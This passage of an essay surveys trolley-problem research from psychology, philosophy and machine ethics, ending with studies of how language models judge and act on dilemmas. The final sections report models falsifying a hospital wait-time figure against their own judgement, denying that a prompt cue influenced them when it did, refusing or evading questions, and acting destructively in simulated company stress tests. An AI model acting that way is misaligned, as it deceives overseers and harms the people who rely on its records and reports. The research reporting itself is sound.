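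In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with twelve healthy people and twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies behind the forehead, and people need it for normal emotional responses. The groups answered impersonal dilemmas similarly, but the six patients gave more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas where the act would save several lives. This is better evidence than a brain scan that emotion affects people's answers, although six patients is a small group. It is less clear that the damage simply removes emotion and leaves patients to decide by reasoning, because Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that patients with this damage were more likely than other people to reject unfair offers of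 money, even though they lost money by doing so.

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested the other half of the theory, that utilitarian answers need more controlled reasoning, in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*. Their 82 participants considered personal dilemmas, and in one condition they also had to press a button whenever the number 5 appeared in a stream of digits. As the theory predicts, the extra task slowed utilitarian answers, by about three quarters of a second, and did not slow the others. But it did not make utilitarian answers less common, though the theory might suggest that it would. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports a larger test with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, in which neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed moral judgements. The evidence that emotion discourages pushing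 is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning produces the utilitarian answer.

### What makes pushing different?

By 2009 Greene had also replaced the broad category of personal dilemmas with a more specific factor, personal force, which an agent uses when his own muscles push the victim. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) varied how the agent on the footbridge kills the man. About 31 per cent of participants approved when the agent pushed him by hand, and 33 per cent when he used a pole. When the agent dropped the man through a trapdoor by throwing a switch, 59 per cent approved, and moving the switch some distance away raised this only to 63 per cent. Personal force therefore mattered, while touching the man or standing near him seemed to make little difference.

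Personal force made little difference when the man's death was a side effect. In one version, the agent runs along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save the five, and knocks a man off on the way. Around 81 per cent approved of this. People seem to object most strongly when the agent uses personal force and needs the victim to be hit to save the others.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They excluded 80.6 per cent of participants from the main analysis, mostly for already knowing such dilemmas. Personal force made the act less acceptable in all three of their groups of countries, which they called Eastern, Southern and Western. It lowered the average rating in the trolley dilemma by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a nine-point scale.

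When Bago and colleagues excluded people who already knew the dilemmas, the combined effect of force and intention was clear only in the West. Including them made the effect clear in the South too, but it remained uncertain in the East. Personal force seems to matter very widely, but it is still unproven that people everywhere care about intention mainly when the agent uses force.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

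John Mikhail, an American legal scholar, thinks the explanation should start with how people understand an act. He argues in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) that people unconsciously analyse an act before they judge it, much as speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

On his account, a person first works out the order of events and what causes what. They then identify the good and bad effects and sort them into the agent's ends, means and side effects. Finally, they apply rules, including a ban on intentional battery (touching or striking someone without consent) and a version of the doctrine of double effect. The man on the footbridge suffers a battery as a means, while the workman on the side track suffers one as a side effect. Emotion may follow this analysis but does not produce the verdict.

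Greene and Mikhail both predict that people will approve more of diverting the trolley with a switch than of pushing a man off a footbridge, so this result doesn't favor either theory. Their predictions differ in other comparisons.

- **Hands or trapdoor.** In both cases the agent intends the man to be hit, so Mikhail's rules give no reason to treat them differently. Greene predicts that the trapdoor will seem more acceptable, and it does, by 59 per cent to 31.
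- **Means or side effect, without force.** Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) compared two versions of the Loop case. In one the man's body stops the trolley, and in the other a heavy object behind him stops it. Nobody uses personal force in either, so Greene's account predicts little difference. Mikhail predicts that people will prefer the second version, and they did, by 72 per cent to 56.
- **Damage to emotion.** If emotion only follows the verdict, losing it should not change people's answers. The patients of Koenigs and colleagues did answer differently, which favours Greene.

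Neither account is adequate as it stands. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene borrowed from Mikhail, suggesting that an automatic alarm checks the agent's plan for harmful steps but does not detect side effects. On this view, the alarm depends on something like Mikhail's analysis, and Greene and Mikhail mainly disagree about whether the verdict comes from an emotional response or a rule.

### Should we trust the intuition against pushing?

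Greene also draws a moral conclusion. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), he suggested that deontological philosophy is largely an attempt to justify emotional reactions after the fact. His later essay *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) argues more carefully, roughly as follows.

1. People's judgement that it is wrong to push the man depends partly on the agent's use of personal force.
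2. Whether an agent uses personal force is morally irrelevant.
3. So the judgement depends partly on something morally irrelevant.
4. We should give less weight to a judgement when we learn this about it.
5. So we should give less weight to the judgement against pushing, and to deontological theories so far as they rest on such judgements.

Greene's second argument is that we should rely more on controlled reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. He compares the mind to a camera, with automatic responses as its automatic settings and controlled reasoning as its manual mode. Automatic responses work well when evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them, but he thinks it would be a miracle if they also worked well on problems nobody has had any experience with. He also thinks controlled reasoning favours consequentialism.

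Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, had replied to the earlier versions in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He thought the best form of Greene's argument was the one about morally irrelevant factors, and that it did not depend on the neuroscience. The second premise is a moral claim, and philosophers would have to defend it in the usual way, by thinking about cases and principles. After that, it would not matter which part of the brain had produced the judgement.

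Berker also doubted that Greene had found the right factor. In another version of Kamm's turntable case, the agent can save the five only by pushing the turntable round, which rams it into a bystander and kills him. Pushing the turntable meets the 2001 definition of a personal harm, but many people think it is permissible.

Greene agreed that no moral conclusion follows from scientific findings alone. He replied that the first premise is a scientific claim, and that people can't discover it by introspection. Hardly anyone who refuses to push the man would give the use of muscles as the reason. If researchers found that judges give longer sentences before lunch, we would need a moral premise to criticise those sentences, but everybody would accept it. We would still have learned something important from the research.

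This is a good defence of using psychology in ethics, but anyone who makes it must accept much of Berker's point about neuroscience, because the evidence for the first premise comes from questionnaires about poles and trapdoors, not from brain scans. The argument also explains away only part of the judgement. About four in ten people still objected to dropping the man through a trapdoor, where the agent uses no personal force on him. A deontologist can say that they object because the agent uses the man as a means, and nobody has shown that using him this way is irrelevant.

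Dale and Gawronski (2023) challenge the psychology itself in *Brains, Trains, and Ethical Claims*. In a standard trolley case, the utilitarian answer is always to act and the deontological answer is to do nothing, so someone who refuses to push may be following a rule against killing or may just be reluctant to intervene. Gawronski and other psychologists developed the CNI model to separate these motives. It estimates how much a person responds to consequences (C) and to moral norms (N), and how much they prefer inaction (I) regardless of either. The psychologists give people four versions of each dilemma, in which a moral norm either forbids or requires an action, and the action does either more good than harm or more harm than good.

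Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) found with this method that a distracting task made people more inclined to do nothing, but did not make them less sensitive to consequences. If that is right, the slower utilitarian answers in Greene's experiment may not show that weighing outcomes takes special effort. Dale and Gawronski conclude that Greene's moral argument lacks the psychological foundation it needs. Their criticism is strongest against his second argument, which relies on a link between controlled reasoning and consequentialism. It is weaker against his argument about personal force, because Bago and colleagues have confirmed that people respond to personal force.

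### Does a utilitarian answer show concern for others?

Utilitarians want everyone's interests to count equally. Most of what this demands doesn't involve killing. For example, it might require a person to give much of his income to strangers abroad. In *'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues asked whether people who approve of sacrificing one person also show this impartial concern. These people tended to score higher on measures of psychopathy and egoism, and were no more concerned than others about humanity as a whole or the distant poor. Many seemed to give the utilitarian answer because harming someone troubled them less than it troubled others.

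Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied that someone who cares a great deal about saving the five can give the same answer as someone who cares little about killing the one. When they estimated these two tendencies separately, the first was associated with concern for the greater good. This supports the idea that some utilitarian answers express moral concern, but it also supports Kahane's warning about inferring a person's motives from the answers alone. In later work, Kahane and colleagues (2018) measured willingness to harm and impartial concern on separate scales, and treated them as two dimensions of utilitarian thinking because ordinary people often show one without the other.

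### From imagined trolleys to real shocks

People's answers might also be a poor guide to what they would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shocks. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

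Of the students who faced real mice, 16 per cent let the shock go to the five mice, compared with 34 per cent of those who imagined the choice. Bostyn and colleagues point out that this is hard for dual-process theory to explain, since a real victim should arouse more emotion and so make people less willing to act. The students' earlier answers to ten standard dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button to redirect the shock, but did predict how much they doubted their choice and how uncomfortable they felt. Students who scored higher on psychopathy gave more utilitarian answers to the standard dilemmas, but were no more likely to redirect the shock.

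There are reasons to be cautious about the mouse experiment. Afterwards, the students put the chance that there would be no shocks at 55 per cent on average, although most said they had felt very uncomfortable. Shocking a mouse is also much less serious than killing a person. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) reported the opposite result from an experiment in which the harm was orphans losing meals, so making a dilemma real does not always make people more willing to act. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to several critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* They calculated that their experiment had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link as strong as the one found among the students who only imagined the mice, but it could still have missed a weaker one.

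Later experiments suggest a weaker link between people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas and their real choices. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the results of the mouse experiments, which Bostyn and colleagues repeated in 2025, as mixed. Dickinson tested a version with money, in which 301 people decided whether a trolley on a screen would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses on the main track or on a side track. All of them had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss of life were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller loss of money every time. But this included easy choices where one track was empty. When somebody had to lose a bonus either way, the difference was only 7 points and may have been due to chance.

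In an experiment with real shocks and human victims, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) told 794 participants that two people would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to a third (*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*). Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well, according to the paper, although Bostyn calls the connection "very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Standing closer to the victims made no significant difference to the choices. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* that, in a study of imagined dilemmas, people who felt closer to the potential victim were less willing to sacrifice him.

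After watching the first shock, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Others said that the pair at least had each other, or that they did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. A standard trolley case gives people no chance to spread the pain more fairly, because it happens only once and nobody on the tracks has already suffered for the others.

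## What has the problem contributed to machine ethics?

Trolley cases became a standard example in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave acceptably when they could harm people, because self-driving cars made the cases look practical. Foot's driver has to choose a track on the spot, but the engineers of a self-driving car can decide years in advance how it will respond when a crash is unavoidable, and their decision will govern every car that runs the same software.

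### Who should a self-driving car protect?

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In a typical scenario, a car is about to hit several pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving and killing its passenger. Of 182 people in the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

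People did not want to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to minimise deaths. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that would protect its passengers at all costs. They also did not want the government to impose the rule. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one legally required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and his colleagues called this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in self-sacrificing cars but don't want to buy one themselves. They warned that a law requiring such cars could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed a safer technology. Whether it would depends on how well intentions stated in 2015, when nobody could buy a self-driving car, predict what people will do.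 The researchers did not expect these attitudes to be permanent.

The survey results are similar to Thomson's late argument that a bystander may not impose a sacrifice on someone else that he would refuse to make himself. Shaver's reply applies here too, since the respondents may be selfish and still be right about which rule is best. In other respects, a crash is an easier case than Thomson's. Like the tram in the Driver case, the car will kill somebody whichever way it goes, so the distinction between killing and letting die hardly arises.

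### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers and several colleagues then built the Moral Machine, the website that also hosted the survey of trolley cases in 42 countries. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 character types. Visitors had to click on one outcome and could not answer that the groups had equal claims.

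Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session varied the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status. The software also randomised whether a group was in the car or on the road, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did not swerve. The researchers could then estimate how much each feature, averaged over all the others, changed a group's chance of being spared.

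In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course.

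The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in the Southern one, which consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. People in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit characters more strongly. People in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

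Nobody in these dilemmas dies as a means of saving others. The experiment therefore used the format of the trolley problem but left out the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases. It is a study of whose lives people prefer to save, and its critics have mostly disputed how well it shows those preferences.

The visitors were self-selected, since they were people who had found a website that had gone viral. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the clusters matched known cultural groupings and that a representative survey on this scale would be nearly impossible. Their correlations make it unlikely that the answers were just noise, but cannot show what a typical Indonesian or Brazilian thinks.

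In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) raised a more damaging objection, arguing that the Moral Machine's forced choice had created the apparent wish to treat people unequally. When respondents could say that a car should treat the two groups alike, most did. A leaning that people disown when they have the chance is a poor basis for a rule, even if, as a defender of the Moral Machine could say, a forced choice exposes leanings that people would be embarrassed to state.

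The scenarios also assumed that the car knows who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable, and conceded that nobody knows how often such dilemmas occur. Their better argument for studying them was that ordinary driving also distributes risk. Bonnefon and colleagues had already posed a dilemma that involves probabilities rather than certain deaths. They asked whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, given that its passenger is more likely to survive the crash than the rider.

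### From preferences to rules

Awad and colleagues compared the survey with the rules that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued in 2017. The commission gave human life priority over animal life, as most visitors did. It left open whether programmers may sacrifice a few people to save many. But it prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. It also held that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

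Awad and colleagues wrote that officials need not follow public opinion, but should be ready to explain their rule when a car kills a child to spare an older person. Germany's lawmakers kept the commission's rule. Since 2021, the country's Road Traffic Act has required driverless cars to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

Some writers doubt that crash dilemmas deserve this attention. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing or turning across traffic, raise more important questions because cars meet them constantly. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) takes the opposite view, that every junction where a collision is imminent is in some form a trolley problem. It proposes a component that learns from human feedback under either a utilitarian theory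 that minimises casualties or a Kantian one that forbids using people as instruments. The Kantian ban would do little in the usual crash scenarios, because a car that swerves into a pedestrian is not using that person to save anyone. Himmelreich seems right that most of the practical questions lie in mundane situations.

### What do language models answer?

Researchers can put the same cases to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, thousands of times at little cost. They usually describe a case, require an answer in a fixed form, repeat the request, and then vary the wording, the language or the people at risk.

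In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models that were recent that spring. All five approved of throwing the switch, but only Google's Gemini 3 Flash approved of pushing the man off the footbridge. On the Loop case, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 approved of turning the trolley, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not. Most of the models thus reproduced the usual human pattern, and they disagreed on Loop, which also divides people.

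Madur also had each model name the ethical theory behind its answer. All five chose "utilitarian" for the switch, and the four that rejected pushing chose "deontological" for the footbridge. Solving the trolley problem requires a single principle that justifies both verdicts, so a model that changes its theory from case to case has not solved it. Turning on the models' reasoning mode changed the theory they named more often than it changed their verdict. Madur adds that the classic cases and their stock answers are almost certainly in the training data, so agreement about the switch may only reflect memorised text.

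Madur's models gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, but *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found much less stability in older models. Himmelreich repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had reported that a reasoning model was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, a finding that would parallel Greene's theory about people. Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time, and mostly refused or avoided the question. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99 per cent of the time.

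"Should I?" and "May I?" are different questions, as they were for Thomson, so this change alone need not be a fault. But GPT-4o also answered yes every time when Himmelreich kept "Should I?" and described the scenario in full. The low figure seems to come from refusals that the original prompt triggered, and is weak evidence of the model's view of killing. In the footbridge case, o3, a reasoning model, approved of pushing in 5 per cent of its answers to the original prompt, 43 per cent when the prompt described the scenario, and 9 per cent when it asked about permissibility. GPT-4o never approved. Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the same lever prompt fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days, though OpenAI listed the model as unchanged.

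In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a related problem when they compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Their answers also depended on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no", unlike those of the human participants, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. A model's refusal to push the man, like a person's, may therefore reflect only a preference for inaction.

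Other tests vary who is at risk. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 models and found that the choices of the commercial models and the larger open ones were relatively close to human preferences. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that answers to such tasks can change when researchers relabel "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings of this kind are unreliable.

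In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two groups to save, for example five young people or six old ones. This is closer to Foot's scarce drug case than to the trolley case, because the model kills nobody. Adding a short cue in favour of one group, such as a sentence giving the user's own preference, shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average. About 18 per cent of the significant shifts went against the cue. The researchers also asked the models whether anything in the prompt had influenced them. In 78 per cent of the cases where the choices had shifted against the cue, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect.

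Jin and colleagues translated Moral Machine dilemmas into more than 100 languages for *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) and found that how closely a model matches human preferences varies with the language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most such tests cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the language in which the model reasons. Language can affect people's answers too, and bilinguals often give more utilitarian ones in a foreign language.

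### Do models act on their answers?

A model answers a trolley dilemma only in text, but models increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks with real tools. Their actions could differ from their answers, just as people's answers to dilemmas only weakly predicted whether they redirected a real shock.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with workplace scenarios. In one, a hospital will get a bonus if emergency patients wait less than 30 minutes on average, but the true average is 38 minutes. In one run, the model reads about an employee called Dana and judges which option is right. In a separate run, the prompt tells the model that it is Dana and asks what it will do. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should record the true figure, but in 20 of 32 runs as Dana it entered 29 minutes. It acted against its judgement in about one in five of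 the scenarios that passed the screening.

Two of the five models showed this gap, including Meta's version of Llama 3.1. Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same base model, did not, so the gap seems to depend on the later stages of training. All five models were small, and the "actions" were choices from a menu, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gap in stress tests in simulated companies, where models that scored well on moral judgement sometimes acted destructively.

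Models can also choose differently when a choice is repeated. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, had eleven older models decide how much money to give up to spare another person electric shocks. When the models made the choice once, they kept 36 pence on average. When they made it trial by trial, they kept £7.28, and descriptions of the victim's reactions lowered this to £4.86. The money, shocks and victim were all imaginary, but a test with a single question would have missed the difference.

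Some researchers study how models handle requests rather than how they judge trolley cases. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24 per cent of requests that would break a deontological principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Developers can learn more about everyday use from such results than from a model's verdict on the footbridge case.

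### Writing the rule down

Value specification is the task of stating what an AI system should aim for and what it must not do. Suppose an engineer considers two simple rules for choices between deaths, "minimise deaths" and "never kill to save people you would otherwise only let die".

| Case | Usual verdict | "Minimise deaths" | "Never kill to save people you would otherwise only let die" |
|---|---|---|---|
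| Driver | He may steer towards the one | Steer | Does not apply, since he kills either way |
| Bystander | He may throw the switch | Throw it | Do not throw it |
| Footbridge | You may not push | Push | Do not push |
| Transplant | The surgeon may not operate | Operate | Do not operate |

Minimising deaths gives the wrong answer for Footbridge and Transplant. The ban on killing gives the wrong answer for Bystander, and it needs a further rule to determine which way the driver should steer. If Thomson was right in 2008 that the bystander may not throw the switch, the ban is compatible with all four correct verdicts. Whether a rule succeeds can therefore depend on a single disputed case.

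The engineer could add an exception for redirecting a threat that already exists. This fits the four usual verdicts, but Kamm's turntable and the Loop case raise the same difficulties for a programmer as for a philosopher. The ban's wording is also hard to apply to a machine. If software that controls a railway's points counts as the driver, the ban lets it switch the track, because it would otherwise kill five people, but if it counts as a bystander, the ban forbids it to send the same signal.

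Another approach is to train a system on people's judgements instead of writing rules. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen introduce machine ethics with trolley cases and driverless trains in *Moral Machines* (2008). They call writing rules "top-down" and training "bottom-up", and expect that engineers will need both. A system trained on people's judgements also picks up whatever influences those judgements. Greene's participants objected much less to dropping a man through a trapdoor than to pushing him by hand. A system that learned this pattern might treat its own ways of killing as more acceptable if it acts by sending signals rather than using muscles.

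A well-chosen rule helps only if it affects what the system does. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim instructed several older GPT models to decide trolley cases on deontological grounds, and GPT-4 essentially ignored the instruction. Reblitz-Richardson found the opposite danger in scenarios where obeying a written approval procedure would harm an absent third party. Letting OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reason first moved them towards obeying the procedure.

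Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the footbridge case to ask why an agent should have such bans at all. In his essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argued that evolution has made people prone to believe that seizing power or breaking rules serves the common good when it mainly benefits them. Someone who thinks killing one person will save five should therefore distrust their own reasoning. Yudkowsky imagined someone replying to a philosopher who poses the case that it would be right for an AI without this flaw to kill the one, but that no human can have the certainty the case stipulates. He admitted that this was something of a dodge, since it refuses the thought experiment.

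The argument supports a ban for any agent whose reasoning is unreliable, whatever the cause. Blandfort and colleagues' results suggest that this includes current language models, which can change their choice of whom to save after one sentence is added and then deny that the sentence mattered. The argument does not explain why pushing would be wrong for an agent that knew the outcome, which is what Foot and Thomson wanted to understand.

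Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They worry that matching human verdicts on carefully chosen scenarios may not test the abilities models need in practice. The hospital example supports this concern. OLMo-3 easily identified the honest entry but would still enter the false one, which a harder moral puzzle would not have revealed. Trolley cases are more useful earlier, when an engineer proposes a rule and needs to know what it would permit.
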